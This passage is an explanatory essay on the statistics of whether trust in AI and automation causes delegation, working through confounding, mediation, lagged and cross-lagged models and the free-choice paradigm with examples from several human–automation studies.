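An example in standardised units shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose trust has no effect on delegation, but some programmers are enthusiastic about new tools. Enthusiasm raises both trust and delegation, and the researchers do not measure it:

trust = 0.5 × reliability + 0.4 × enthusiasm + other causes of trust

delegation = 0.3 × reliability + 0.4 × enthusiasm + other causes of delegation

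Among programmers with the same version, trust and delegation still rise and fall together, because both depend on enthusiasm. Their covariance is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Reliability accounts for 0.5² = 0.25 of the variance of trust, which leaves 0.75. The regression therefore gives

b = 0.16 / 0.75 ≈ 0.21

indirect effect = 0.5 × 0.21 ≈ 0.11

The true indirect effect is zero. The analysis also underestimates the direct effect, at 0.19 instead of 0.30. Programmers who trust the worse version as much as others trust the better one tend to be enthusiasts, who delegate more whichever version they use. Comparing the versions at equal levels of trust therefore understates the better version's effect on delegation.

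A larger sample wouldn't help. With 200 programmers, b would be statistically significant about 80% of the time, and with several thousand, almost always.

The same correlations could come from real mediation or from an effect of delegation on trust. In each row of the following table, reliability correlates with trust at 0.50 and with delegation at 0.30, and trust correlates with delegation at 0.31.

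| What is going on | Trust depends on | Delegation depends on | True indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust affects delegation | 0.50 × reliability | 0.19 × reliability + 0.21 × trust | 0.11 |
| Enthusiasm affects both | 0.50 × reliability + 0.40 × enthusiasm | 0.30 × reliability + 0.40 × enthusiasm | 0 |
| Delegation affects trust | 0.45 × reliability + 0.18 × delegation | 0.30 × reliability | 0 |

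A mediation analysis would give an indirect effect of 0.11 in all three cases, so the researchers could not tell from the three correlations which case applied.

The analysis can also underestimate how much of the effect trust carries. Suppose reliability affects delegation only through trust, with a path a of 0.5 and a path b of 0.4, for a total effect of 0.20. If a fifth of the variation in trust scores is random error, the analysis will find an indirect effect of 0.15 and a direct effect of 0.05. Researchers would conclude that trust partially mediates the effect, although it carries all of it. A finding of partial mediation is therefore possible whether trust carries all of the effect or none of it.

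### The assumption behind path b

Path b is the effect of trust only if differences in trust among people with the same version are as good as random. This requires that, after the researchers adjust for what they measured beforehand, nothing else affects both trust and delegation, and that delegation does not affect trust. *Causal Mediation Analysis with an Application to a Job Search* calls the assumptions needed to identify a causal mechanism strong and untestable, and notes that many social scientists had paid them little attention until recently.

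The same paper outlines a sensitivity analysis, which estimates how far the assumption would have to fail to change the conclusion. A common version uses the parts of trust and delegation that the model does not explain, which are uncorrelated if the assumption holds. The researcher supposes that they correlate at 0.05, then 0.10 and so on, and recalculates the indirect effect each time. In the example with enthusiasm, the indirect effect disappears at a correlation of about 0.19.

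We can also calculate how strong the missing factor would have to be. To explain away the result, its effect on trust multiplied by its effect on delegation has to reach 0.16. Two effects of 0.4 would be enough, as would 0.8 and 0.2. If trust and delegation instead correlated at 0.5 among people with the same version, the product would have to reach about 0.41, for example through two effects of about 0.64. Enthusiasm for new tools alone probably couldn't account for that. But a sensitivity analysis can't establish whether a strong enough factor exists, so readers have to judge that from what they know about the task and the people.

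In *Yes, but what's the mechanism?* (2010), Bullock, Green and Ha warn that even experiments cannot remove some threats to conclusions about mediators. One arises when people respond differently. Suppose half the programmers read every change the agent makes. When the agent improves, they notice and their trust rises by one point. But they decide what to delegate based on the changes they have read, so their trust has no effect. The other half never notice the improvement, but each point of trust would lead them to delegate one more task.

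On average, the improvement in reliability raises a programmer's trust by 0.5 points, and each point of trust raises delegation by 0.5 tasks. The product of these averages is 0.25 tasks. But the improvement doesn't change any programmer's delegation by raising trust, because the programmers who come to trust the agent more don't delegate more as a result.

### What the studies of reliability found

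In *The Role of Trust as a Mediator Between System Characteristics and Response Behaviors* (2015), Chancey, Bliss and colleagues had 44 people fly a simulated aircraft while responding to a warning system. The system was right 90 per cent of the time in one condition and 60 per cent in the other. For some people its errors were mostly false alarms, and for others mostly missed events. The researchers measured trust halfway through the session so that the measurement would come before some of the behaviour they wanted to explain.

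Trust partially mediated the effect of reliability on how often people agreed with the system, but not on how quickly they reacted. It also did not mediate any effect of the type of error. Chancey and colleagues advise caution about assuming that trust is the main link between a system's errors and people's responses. Chancey (2013) first reported the experiment in a master's thesis with the same title, where he noted that several recent studies that accounted for time order had failed to confirm mediation.

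These experiments are small, so a finding of no mediation may also be wrong. If 44 people each saw one level of reliability, path a was 0.5 and the true effect of trust (path b) was 0.2, the analysis would detect path b less than a quarter of the time. Chancey and colleagues tested each person at both levels, which usually makes an experiment more sensitive, but they could still have missed a modest effect.

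Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, proposed that trust mediates the effect of reliability only when people face a noticeable choice and depending on the system involves some risk. People have to decide how to respond to an alarm, but when the system is silent, they may go along with it without asking themselves whether they trust it. The researchers gave 88 people similar tasks and assigned them to a high-risk or a low-risk group.

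The results partly fit the proposal. Trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance with warnings, but the evidence favoured no mediation for the effect of missed events on reliance, in the narrow sense of accepting the absence of a warning. Chancey and Handley used a Bayesian analysis for this, which is more informative than a non-significant result because it weighs the evidence for mediation against the evidence for its absence.

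Their more detailed findings are less certain. They asked separately about trust in the system's performance, its process and its purpose. In the high-risk group only, trust in purpose mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance, and trust in process mediated their effect on reliance. But false alarms had no overall effect on reliance. An opposing influence could have cancelled the indirect effect, or the indirect effect could be due to chance. With three aspects of trust, two behaviours, two types of error and two risk groups, there are 24 possible indirect effects. If none were real, testing each at the usual 5 per cent level would still produce about one significant result.

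Chancey's dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), arranges the three aspects in a chain. In this model, false alarms first affect trust in performance, which affects the other two aspects and, through them, behaviour. Random assignment supports only the first link, from false alarms to trust in performance. The three aspects can be arranged in six orders, and all six fit the data equally well if the model includes every path between them. The dissertation's order is based on theory.

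The clearest support for mediation comes from Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass (2020), in *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions*. They had 32 people supervise a swarm of drones that searched for targets and recommended whether to collect each one. Changing how often the recommendations were right changed people's trust, and trust significantly mediated the effect on how often they followed the swarm. People with a more reliable swarm accepted more good recommendations but rejected fewer bad ones, as we would expect if they had become more willing to accept recommendations in general.

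Hussein and colleagues conclude that trust is "not a mere by-product of the interaction" because it helps to predict reliance. But a by-product can be a good predictor. In the example above, trust predicts delegation because it indicates who is enthusiastic, even though it has no effect on delegation.

Their analysis had an advantage over the simple method because it compared each person with herself. *Two-Condition Within-Participant Statistical Mediation Analysis* (Montoya and Hayes, 2017) covers the basic case, in which researchers measure the mediator and the outcome for each person in two conditions. Path a is the average change in trust between the conditions, and path b depends on whether people whose trust changed more also changed their behaviour more. A stable trait such as enthusiasm cancels out if its effects on a person's trust and reliance don't differ between the conditions.

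The analysis does not remove the influence of a trait that affects how strongly people respond. Suppose reliability falls. One operator notices nearly every error, his trust falls by three points, and he accepts 30 per cent fewer recommendations. Another notices only a few errors, her trust falls by one point, and she accepts 10 per cent fewer. The analysis would attribute a 10 per cent drop in acceptances to each point of lost trust, even if both operators were only reacting to the errors they had seen.

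An experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey, of the Berlin Institute of Technology, suggests that this matters. They varied how often an alarm was right and kept its other properties the same. People's estimates of the alarm's reliability predicted how often they responded to it, but the researchers could not establish that trust mediated the effect. As with the gig drivers, this result is evidence against an effect of trust only if trust is defined to exclude expected accuracy.

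### When trust predicts reliance but mediates nothing

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, found a link between trust and reliance on an AI assistant but no mediation. Their experiment varied the assistant's manner rather than its reliability. They asked 407 people in Britain whether to approve a flood-barrier budget that experts had recommended for a fictional city. Each person then talked to the assistant, which was based on GPT-5.4 and argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. After the conversation, each person decided again.

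All the assistants used the same arguments. Some were warm, with greetings, praise and emojis, and some explained the arguments through the person's job, studies or hobbies. Of the people who had first approved the budget, 57 per cent now rejected it. The researchers counted this switch as reliance on the assistant. Neither warmth nor personalisation detectably changed the percentage who switched.

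People noticed both treatments. They rated the warm assistants as warmer, at 5.41 out of 7 against 4.49, and recognised when an assistant had used their background. But neither treatment significantly changed what the researchers call competent trust. This kind of trust did predict reliance, with a standardised coefficient of 0.209 (p = 0.040). The indirect effects through it are the products of the two paths:

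| Treatment | Effect on competent trust (a) | Competent trust and reliance (b) | Indirect effect (a × b) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | −0.063 | 0.209 | −0.013 | −0.046 to 0.020 |
| Personalisation | −0.101 | 0.209 | −0.021 | −0.059 to 0.016 |

The indirect effect is the product of path a, the treatment's effect on trust, and path b, the association between trust and reliance among people who talked to the same kind of assistant. If the treatment hardly changes trust, the product will be close to zero however strongly trust predicts reliance. Warmth and personalisation had little or no effect on reliance through competent trust, but this result, like Shirase's, does not show whether trust affects reliance.

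If warmth had instead raised competent trust by 0.5, the same path b would have given an indirect effect of about 0.10, and the researchers might well have reported that trust mediates the effect of warmth on reliance. But the evidence that trust affects reliance would have been no better, because it would still have come from comparing people who differed in trust for unknown reasons.

There are two reasons to doubt that 0.209 is the effect of trust in this experiment. First, as in the speed-dating experiment, participants rated their trust only after deciding, so following the advice may have raised their ratings. Yazan and colleagues therefore say that the association does not establish trust as a mechanism. Second, despite its name, the scale for competent trust asked whether the assistant was honest and unbiased and had integrity, not whether it was likely to be right.

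The coefficient also depends on which variables the model holds constant. One is emotional trust (how secure, comfortable and content people felt about relying on the assistant), which correlated with competent trust at about 0.77. Another is agreeableness, which the researchers measured partly by asking whether people were "generally trusting". The coefficient therefore comes from comparing people who are alike in much of what we would ordinarily call trust.

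The data also contain a factor that could hide an effect of trust. People who said they knew more about AI had lower competent trust in the assistant but relied on it more. If Yazan and colleagues had not measured this, their estimate of trust's effect would probably have been slightly lower. Factors they did not measure could have biased it in either direction.

### What these studies can still contribute

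Mediation studies give good evidence about path a, the effect of the treatment on trust. When researchers randomise reliability or warmth, they can measure how much each one changes trust. A treatment that doesn't change trust can't affect reliance through it, so a study can rule out a large role for trust in a particular treatment's effect if it measures trust well and has enough participants to exclude all but a tiny change. Estimates of path b, the effect of trust on reliance, are less informative, but a sensitivity analysis can show how strong a common cause of trust and reliance would have to be to explain the result.

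If Chancey and Handley are right, trust should matter more when a coding agent asks permission to delete a database than when it carries on without asking and the programmer must interrupt unprompted to stop it. Researchers could test this by randomising both whether the agent asks and what programmers learn about its past performance, then checking whether that information has a larger effect on what programmers allow when the agent asks.

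## Does measuring trust before the decision settle the direction?

In the experiments by Yazan and colleagues and by Yin and colleagues, people rated their trust after deciding whether to follow the AI, so the decision may have affected the rating. Researchers can rule this out by asking about trust first. In a lagged analysis, they use the trust a person reports at one point to predict what she delegates at the next. For example, a programmer might rate her trust in her coding agent after every task, and researchers would check whether she delegates the next task more often after a high rating than after a low one.

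If she gives the rating at 10.04 and makes the choice at 10.05, the choice can't have changed the rating. But something before 10.04 may have affected both, such as what she chose to delegate earlier in the day.

### Trust and use over time in a simulated plant

John Lee's *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992) reports four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Operators could run parts of the plant by hand or use three automatic controllers. Lee tracked how their trust in the controllers, their confidence in their own manual control and their use of the automation changed over time.

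In the second experiment, Lee fitted a time-series model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias towards or against automation. The model accounted for 60.9 to 86.5 per cent of the variance in the use of the three controllers. In the third experiment, the same kind of model described what operators did when the plant had different faults.

These percentages look enormous beside the 2 per cent that Patton's average correlation implies, but they are not the share that trust explains. Lee's model belongs to the autoregressive family, in which earlier values of a series help to predict later ones. A simple model of this kind would be

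use in this run = a × use in the last run + b × (trust − self-confidence) + the operator's bias + chance

The percentage describes the whole equation, in which only b concerns trust. If an operator's use correlated at 0.8 from one run to the next, use in the previous run would account for 64 per cent of the variance by itself, even if b were zero.

The biases can have the same effect. In the later rerun of the plant task, six of the nine operators never switched between manual and automatic control. A model that gave each operator a bias could predict those six operators' choices without using any measure of their trust. Lee also found that the biases matched operators' general attitudes to automation, which may well have affected their trust in these controllers too.

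The subtraction in the equation reflects Lee and Moray's proposal that operators weigh trust against self-confidence when deciding whether to use automation. It assumes that a one-point rise in self-confidence offsets a one-point rise in trust.

A later model, from *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006), treats reliance as a repeated decision in which the operator's preference for automatic or manual control evolves. If preferences carry over from one decision to the next, earlier choices will help to predict later ones, and a lagged analysis that omits earlier choices may attribute their predictive power to trust.

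### Delegating one question at a time

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, collected much more detailed data. They had 240 American adults do three tasks with a simulated AI system, which was right 30 per cent of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60 per cent at planning a day's travel and 90 per cent at answering questions about pictures. Everyone did all three tasks in random order, with ten questions in each, for a total of 7,200 decisions. Participants could earn a bonus for doing well.

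For each question, people chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI answer for them. They then saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and their own answer if they gave one. Afterwards they estimated the chance that the AI would get the next question right, from 0 to 100, and rated their confidence in doing the task themselves. They also rated how much they agreed that they trusted the system and could rely on it.

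In this experiment, people saw the AI's answer whether or not they had delegated, so those who rarely delegated received as much evidence about the AI as those who always did. With a real coding agent, a programmer who does a task herself doesn't see how the agent would have done it, so what she learns about the agent depends on which tasks she delegates.

People's estimates, before a question, of the chance that the AI would answer it correctly predicted whether they delegated it. Biswas and colleagues modeled the log-odds of delegating, which is the logarithm of the chance of delegating divided by the chance of not delegating. With self-confidence held constant, the coefficient for believed accuracy was 1.92. This means the predicted log-odds were 1.92 higher for a person certain that the AI would be right than for one who gave it no chance.

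A ten-point rise in believed accuracy therefore adds 0.192 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 1.21. If a person was equally likely to delegate or not, her chance of delegating would rise from 50 per cent to about 55 per cent (1.21/2.21). The other models give similar or smaller changes.

| Predictor | Coefficient | Chance of delegating after a ten-point rise, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
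| Believed accuracy, alone | 1.82 | 54.5% |
| Believed accuracy, with self-confidence held constant | 1.92 | 54.8% |
| Self-confidence, with believed accuracy held constant | −1.54 | 46.2% |
| Believed accuracy, grammar task | 2.10 | 55.2% |
| Believed accuracy, travel task | 1.42 | 53.6% |
| Believed accuracy, picture task | 1.18 | 52.9% |

The paper's introduction says that self-confidence did not predict delegation once the model included beliefs, but the results show that it did. The results also give some support to Lee and Moray's subtraction. If believed accuracy and self-confidence both rise by ten points, the gap between them stays the same, and the model predicts that delegation rises only from 50 to 51 per cent.

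But believed accuracy is only part of trust. Biswas and colleagues also asked about trust before every decision, but they report no model that uses those ratings to predict delegation. Their result shows that people who expect the AI to be right tend to delegate to it, but it does not test trust as a whole.

Believed accuracy also doesn't fully explain when people delegated. At the same stated belief, the odds of delegating were 3.2 times as high for a picture question as for a grammar question. Within a single task, a gap that large would correspond to a difference of about 65 points in believed accuracy.

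Biswas and colleagues conclude that people rely on AI mainly because of their beliefs rather than its objective performance. The experiment cannot fully separate the two, because the AI was always best at pictures and worst at grammar. People may have delegated picture questions because they found them harder, or because the AI's good record influenced them in ways their estimates did not capture.

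### What asking first leaves open

A stable trait that affects both trust and delegation can make an earlier trust rating predict a later choice, just as it can make two simultaneous measures correlate. In this experiment, people's general tendency to trust automation may be such a trait. Each extra point on a five-point scale of this tendency was associated with an 8.4-point higher initial estimate of the AI's accuracy. It was also associated with 1.34 times the odds of delegating, even among people with the same current belief about the AI.

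When Biswas and colleagues held this tendency constant, along with knowledge of AI and enjoyment of thinking, the coefficient for believed accuracy fell only from 1.82 to 1.76, so the tendency as measured explains little of the relationship. But a short questionnaire measures it imperfectly, and other lasting differences, such as impatience or a wish to stay in charge, might matter more.

Comparing each person with herself would remove such differences, but the delegation models do not include this comparison. Biswas and colleagues do make it when they examine whether beliefs carry over between tasks. Across people, a ten-point difference in belief at the end of one task predicted a difference of about three points at the start of the next. When they compared people with themselves, the predicted difference fell to 0.4 points, which they could not distinguish from zero.

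That comparison used only two observations per person and probably underestimated how much beliefs carry over between tasks. Suppose someone begins the second task with an unusually high guess. She will probably end that task with a fairly high belief, but her first guess in the third task will look low compared with her first guess in the second. This pushes the estimate down even if beliefs do carry over.

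The random order of the tasks gives better evidence that people's estimates carry over from one task to the next. People who had just finished the task where the AI was right 90 per cent of the time began the next task with estimates about 5 points higher than people who had just finished the 30 per cent task. Some of the carry-over is therefore real, but the original figure of three points in ten may partly reflect that some people are more optimistic than others. Task order could also serve as an instrument for belief, if it affects delegation only through belief.

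Earlier delegation can bring reverse causation back in. Suppose that delegating one task makes a programmer rate the agent more highly afterwards, and that she also tends to repeat her last choice. In standardised units,

trust after the first task = 0.3 × delegating the first task + other causes

delegating the second task = 0.5 × delegating the first task + other causes

Trust comes before the second choice and correlates with it at 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, but has no effect on it. Researchers can account for this by holding the earlier choice constant, which the models by Biswas and colleagues do not do. Even then, one yes-or-no choice is a poor measure of a habit, so it would be better to include several earlier choices.

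Recent experience is harder to remove. If an agent has just fixed a bug neatly, the programmer may rate it higher and also delegate the next bug to it, perhaps only because she repeats whatever worked last time. In Lee's first experiment, a fault affected trust over several runs, which suggests that such influences can last. An operator who was still repairing the damage from the fault might also have kept using manual control during those runs. His trust after one run would then predict his use of automation in the next, even if trust did not affect that use.

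Researchers can hold constant whether the AI was right on the last question. Biswas and colleagues describe such a check but report no result from it. If the last outcome affects trust, and trust then affects the next choice, holding that outcome constant may remove part of what researchers want to find.

The first question in each task offers another check because people had not yet seen the AI do that task. For these 720 decisions, Biswas and colleagues report a coefficient only for self-confidence. It was −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −1.4 to 1.0, so the true value could be nearly as large as the main model's estimate or have the opposite sign.

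Researchers may also measure trust before people delegate but after they have decided to. A programmer who already intends to delegate the next task may report more trust to fit that decision.

Biswas and colleagues have the data for a stronger analysis. They recorded 30 decisions per person, with a trust rating before each one, so they could test whether the same person delegates more after rating the system higher than usual, controlling for that person's recent choices and the AI's recent answers. A positive result would be hard to attribute to temperament or simple habit, though it could still arise if people had already decided to delegate before they rated their trust.

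### When trust predicts the next switch

*Adjust for Trust* used a similar sequence with advice. Participants answered 30 science questions or, if they were doctors, diagnosed 30 patients. For each one, they gave an initial answer, saw the AI's recommendation and stated confidence, and gave a final answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers then compared that rating with what the person did on the next problem, if the person and the AI initially disagreed on it.

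One study had 60 people answer science questions, half of them with an overconfident AI, and also included 20 doctors. People were more likely to switch to the AI's answer after reporting high trust, and the correlation between trust and switching ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 across the three groups. Doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40 per cent otherwise.

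Those correlations are much higher than Patton's 0.15 mainly because they describe averages rather than individual decisions. The researchers pooled everyone's decisions, grouped them by the last trust rating, and correlated trust level with the share of decisions in which people switched. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions.

Suppose each extra point of trust raises the chance of switching by exactly 4 percentage points, people switch about half the time, and trust ratings have a standard deviation of 2. The averages would lie on a straight line, with a correlation of 1, but trust would correlate with individual decisions at only 0.04 × 2/0.5 = 0.16. So a correlation of 0.9 between averages is compatible with the weak correlations in Patton's review.

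Pooling also reintroduces stable differences between people. The paper acknowledges that a person whose trust is generally low contributes more of the low-trust decisions. If she also tends to stick to her first answer whatever she thinks of the AI, the switching rate at low trust will partly reflect that tendency.

Skill could have a similar effect. A doctor who finds the cases difficult will often see the AI do better than she does, which may raise her trust. She will also be less sure of her own diagnoses, and so more willing to give them up.

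The paper describes the errors as "trust-induced" and tests ways to reduce them. In one test, the AI gave reasons for its recommendation when trust was below 5, and this cut people's rejections of correct advice by 13 to 31 per cent. The researchers assigned people to this treatment at random, so the evidence that the reasons helped is fairly strong. But the treatment would help in the same way if low trust merely identified people who were about to reject good advice because of something else, so the result doesn't show that low trust caused the rejections.

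### Following people for months

Researchers who want to study longer periods can ask the same people about trust and delegation several times. They often analyse the answers with a cross-lagged panel model, which predicts each quantity from earlier values of both. With surveys of programmers in January and February, it would have two equations:

delegation in February = a × delegation in January + b × trust in January + other causes

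trust in February = c × trust in January + d × delegation in January + other causes

The cross-lagged coefficients are b and d. If b is clearly positive and d is near zero, researchers may conclude that trust leads to delegation and not the other way round. The model is better than a simple lagged correlation because it holds January's delegation constant when estimating b.

It can still go wrong when people differ in lasting ways, as Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman argued in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* (2015). Suppose each programmer has a stable level of trust and a stable level of delegation, and that her answers vary around these levels at random from month to month. Neither affects the other, but people with high stable trust tend to have high stable delegation, perhaps because both like new tools. If each measure correlates with itself at 0.6 from January to February, and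 trust correlates with delegation at 0.2 both within a month and between months, the model will estimate

b = (0.2 − 0.6 × 0.2)/(1 − 0.2²) ≈ 0.08

With 1,000 programmers, b would be statistically significant about nine times in ten, even though the true effect is zero. d would also be 0.08, so researchers would probably report that trust and delegation reinforce each other.

Controlling for a programmer's January delegation score does not solve the problem, because that score only partly measures her stable level of delegation. Her January trust score gives more information about that level, which appears in the model as an effect of trust.

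Hamaker and colleagues proposed separating each person's stable level from her changes around it. The revised model tests whether a programmer who trusts her agent more than she usually does in January delegates more than she usually does in February. In the example, the changes are unrelated, so b and d would both be zero on average. The model needs at least three rounds of surveys, because two are not enough to tell a stable level from a change that happens to last.

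Measuring trust before the decision does not rule out common causes that change over time. If a better version of the agent comes out in January, programmers may trust it more at once but hand over more work only in February, when they start new projects. Their trust would then rise before their delegation, even if the new version caused each increase separately.

The interval between surveys matters too. Suppose the agent deletes a programmer's file on 3 March. She loses trust in the agent, approves every action by hand for a week, and returns to her usual settings by the 10th. Surveys on the first of each month would miss both the loss of trust and any effect it had on her behaviour.

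## Does delegating change trust?

According to Patton, Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested in 1989 that depending on automation makes people trust it more, because we want to trust the things and people we depend on. If Sheridan was right, a programmer who hands her tests to a coding agent will come to trust it more because she handed them over.

Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, returns to seven attributes of trust that he first proposed in an early paper on military command and control. Five describe the automation, such as its reliability and usefulness, and the other two, familiarity and dependence, describe the user. This makes dependence part of trust rather than a cause of it. Sheridan also defines trust partly as a propensity to use the automation despite the risk. If trust includes use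 by definition, we can't test whether use changes trust. Patton's version of the claim avoids this problem by separating the attitude from the behaviour.

Delegation could change trust in several ways. The programmer sees the agent's results and learns from them. She may justify her choice to herself, or infer from it that she must trust the agent. She may also get used to the agent, even if her employer made her use it. These explanations sometimes make opposite predictions. For example, if the agent often fails, learning from its results should lower her trust, while justifying her choice should raise it.

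### Learning from results that only users see

A programmer who never delegates to an agent has little chance to find out that she is wrong about it. We can calculate how much this matters with a model by Guo and Yang, one of those covered in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*. In the model, a person's trust is the share of successes in her experience of the system:

trust = successes / (successes + failures)

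Each success or failure can count for more or less than one, and the starting numbers represent what she expects before she uses the system.

Suppose Ana and Ruth get the same agent, which is right 80 per cent of the time. Ana starts as if she had seen six successes in ten tasks, and Ruth as if she had seen four. Each delegates only if she expects the agent to succeed at least half the time, so Ana delegates and Ruth does not.

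| Tasks so far | Ana's trust | Ruth's trust | Ruth's trust if she had delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| 10 | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| 40 | 76% | 40% | 72% |
| 90 | 78% | 40% | 76% |

The gap between them grows from 20 points to 38. If both had delegated, it would have shrunk to 2. A researcher who surveyed them after 90 tasks would find that the more trusting programmer delegates and the less trusting one doesn't. Ana did delegate because she trusted the agent, but her delegating caused nearly half the gap the researcher sees.

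Learning can also lower trust. If a third programmer began by expecting the agent to succeed 95 per cent of the time, 90 delegated tasks would lower her estimate to about 82 per cent. The effect of delegation on trust therefore depends on where people start, and its average could be close to zero in a group with both optimists and pessimists. But people correct their expectations by delegating, so pessimists who don't delegate stay too pessimistic. Over time, this should leave more people trusting a good agent too little than too much.

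People's trust in an automated aid seems to change more when it fails than when it succeeds. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* found this in 75 participants, who used an aid in 40 trials of a task where they had to recognise images they had seen earlier. Their trust adjustments also showed outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out.

If one failure counts as much as two successes, trust in an agent that is right 80 per cent of the time will settle at 0.8/(0.8 + 2 × 0.2), or about 67 per cent. A person could therefore give up a useful agent. In the earlier example, a success saved the programmer 30 minutes and a failure lost her 90, so delegating was worthwhile only if the agent succeeded at least 75 per cent of the time. With her trust at 67 per cent, she would eventually stop delegating to an agent that saved her six minutes per task on average, and would then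 see no more successes that might change her mind.

This assumes that users notice when the agent fails. If Ana missed half of its errors, she would see it succeed 90 per cent of the time, and her trust would reach 87 per cent after 90 tasks, above the agent's actual success rate of 80 per cent. In Ma and colleagues' experiment with professionals, none of the eleven people whose models contained the agent's error noticed it. Some failures are much easier to notice, such as the unapproved email that gave students what Pochampally and colleagues call delegation regret.

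There is good evidence that people change their trust in automation after seeing it succeed or fail. There is less evidence that delegating gives them information others lack, because researchers often show all participants the same results, as Biswas and colleagues did in their experiment. At work, usually only those who delegate see the results, so trust and delegation may reinforce each other more than they do in the laboratory.

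### Justifying a choice

Two theories of attitudes predict that choosing something makes people like it more, even if they learn nothing new about it. According to cognitive dissonance theory, a choice between similar options causes discomfort, because the rejected option has good points and the chosen one has bad points. People reduce the discomfort by thinking better of what they chose. According to self-perception theory, people learn what they prefer partly by watching what they do. For example, a programmer who lets her agent edit her code unchecked might conclude that she trusts it.

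Much of the evidence comes from the free-choice experiment, which the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. People rate or rank a set of items, such as art prints, and choose between two that they rated about equally. They then rate the set again. Dozens of studies have found that the chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's rating tends to fall, a pattern called spreading.

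*How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (Chen and Risen, 2010) argued that such experiments can show spreading even if nobody's preferences change. An experiment on trust would have the same problem. Suppose two programmers both rate their trust in an agent at 6 out of 10, but these ratings contain some error, and their real levels of trust are 7 and 5. The first programmer delegates and the second does not. When they rate the agent again, their ratings will on average be 7 and 5. Delegating will seem to have raised trust by a point, and declining to have lowered it by the same amount, although neither programmer's trust has changed.

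The false result appears because trust, or something correlated with it, influenced the choice to delegate. A researcher could therefore mistake an effect of trust on delegation for an effect of delegation on trust.

Chen and Risen give another example, from an experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom with four-year-olds and capuchin monkeys. The researchers found three items that a child seemed to like equally and offered the child a choice between two of them, A and B. If the child took A, the researchers then offered B and C. Children took the rejected item, B, only 37 per cent of the time, which looked like evidence that rejecting it had made them like it less.

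But if children slightly prefer some items to others, we should expect a child who picks A over B to then take B over C only about a third of the time, not 50 per cent, even if the first choice had no effect on them. Three items can be ranked in six ways, and a child who picks A over B probably has one of the three rankings that put A above B: ABC, ACB or CAB. In two of these, C is above B.

To separate the effect of choosing from what a choice reveals, Chen and Risen had 80 students rank fifteen art prints twice. Half of them chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints before the second ranking, and the other half chose afterwards. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by an average of 2.20 places in the group that had already chosen, but they also moved apart by 1.75 places in the group that had not yet chosen, where the choice could not have caused the change.

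In a second experiment, 100 students knew that they would receive the print they chose. The prints spread by 1.94 places among those who chose first and by 0.94 among those who chose later, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Combining the two experiments, with more weight on the more precise one, gives an estimate that choosing increased spreading by about 0.8 places, with a confidence interval from just below zero to 1.6. Choosing may well have had an effect, but it was probably less than half the size the traditional method would suggest.

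### What the proof does and does not rule out

Chen and Risen also offered a mathematical proof that the traditional method will show spreading even when preferences are stable. They assumed that ratings reflect preferences with some error but no bias, and that choices depend at least partly on preferences. If people first rate two items D points apart, those who then choose the higher-rated item probably like it more, relative to the other, than those who choose the lower-rated one. If the average gap across everyone's second ratings is still D, the average will be larger than D in the first group and smaller than D in the second. In both groups, the chosen item will have gained on the rejected one.

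Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, show that the claim is false in general. The average gap need not stay at D, because error may have exaggerated it in the first ratings. For example, suppose a programmer prefers one agent to another by one point, but rates them two points apart. Her next ratings will be one point apart on average. If she chooses the agent she prefers nine times in ten, the expected spreading is

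0.9 × (1 − 2) + 0.1 × (2 − 1) = −0.8

The chosen agent's rating seems to fall relative to the other agent's, although the person's preference is stable. But if the first ratings are equal, error cannot have exaggerated a gap between them, and Alós-Ferrer and Shi prove that spreading, the rise in the chosen agent's rating relative to the other's, will then be positive.

They agree that the traditional experiment is flawed, but think the older results are still informative. They argue that if the flaw can push results in either direction, it doesn't easily explain why researchers have so consistently found positive spreading. This argument is not fully convincing, because researchers usually offer people a choice between items with equal or similar ratings, and the flaw always produces positive spreading when the ratings are equal.

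Other designs provide better evidence. Alós-Ferrer and Shi describe an experiment in which people believed they had chosen an option when the experimenter had fixed the result in advance. The choice could not reveal their preferences, but they still came to rate the option higher. In another design, researchers offered people one item alongside an unattractive alternative, so that they would almost certainly choose it, and a second item alongside an attractive alternative, so that they would almost certainly reject it. This also changed their preferences. *Choice both affects and reflects preferences* (2014), a reply to Chen and Risen, takes a similar position in its title.

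None of this research concerns trust in automation, and there are reasons to expect a smaller effect there. Unlike an art print, an agent keeps producing evidence of how good it is, including its mistakes. A programmer can also take back a task later, so she may feel less need to defend her decision to delegate it. But if she has recommended the agent to her team, she would have more to justify.

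Patton's experiment with trucks offers weak evidence on whether using an automated alert increases trust in it. Students who began the task by hand later turned on the alert 65 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for those who began with the alert. If using the alert increased trust, the first group should have trusted it more, but average trust was 5.42 in that group and 5.43 in the other. However, even if using the alert raised a student's trust by a full point, a difference of 14 percentage points in use would raise the group's average by only 0.14, which Patton could not have detected with about 150 students.

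### Use without choice

People who have to use a system see its results, but they didn't choose to use it and so have no decision to justify. Suppose Ruth's employer requires her to delegate 40 tasks that she expected the agent to fail. Her trust would rise from 40 to 72 per cent, as in the table above. She would probably keep delegating after the requirement ended, because she would now expect the agent to succeed more than half the time.

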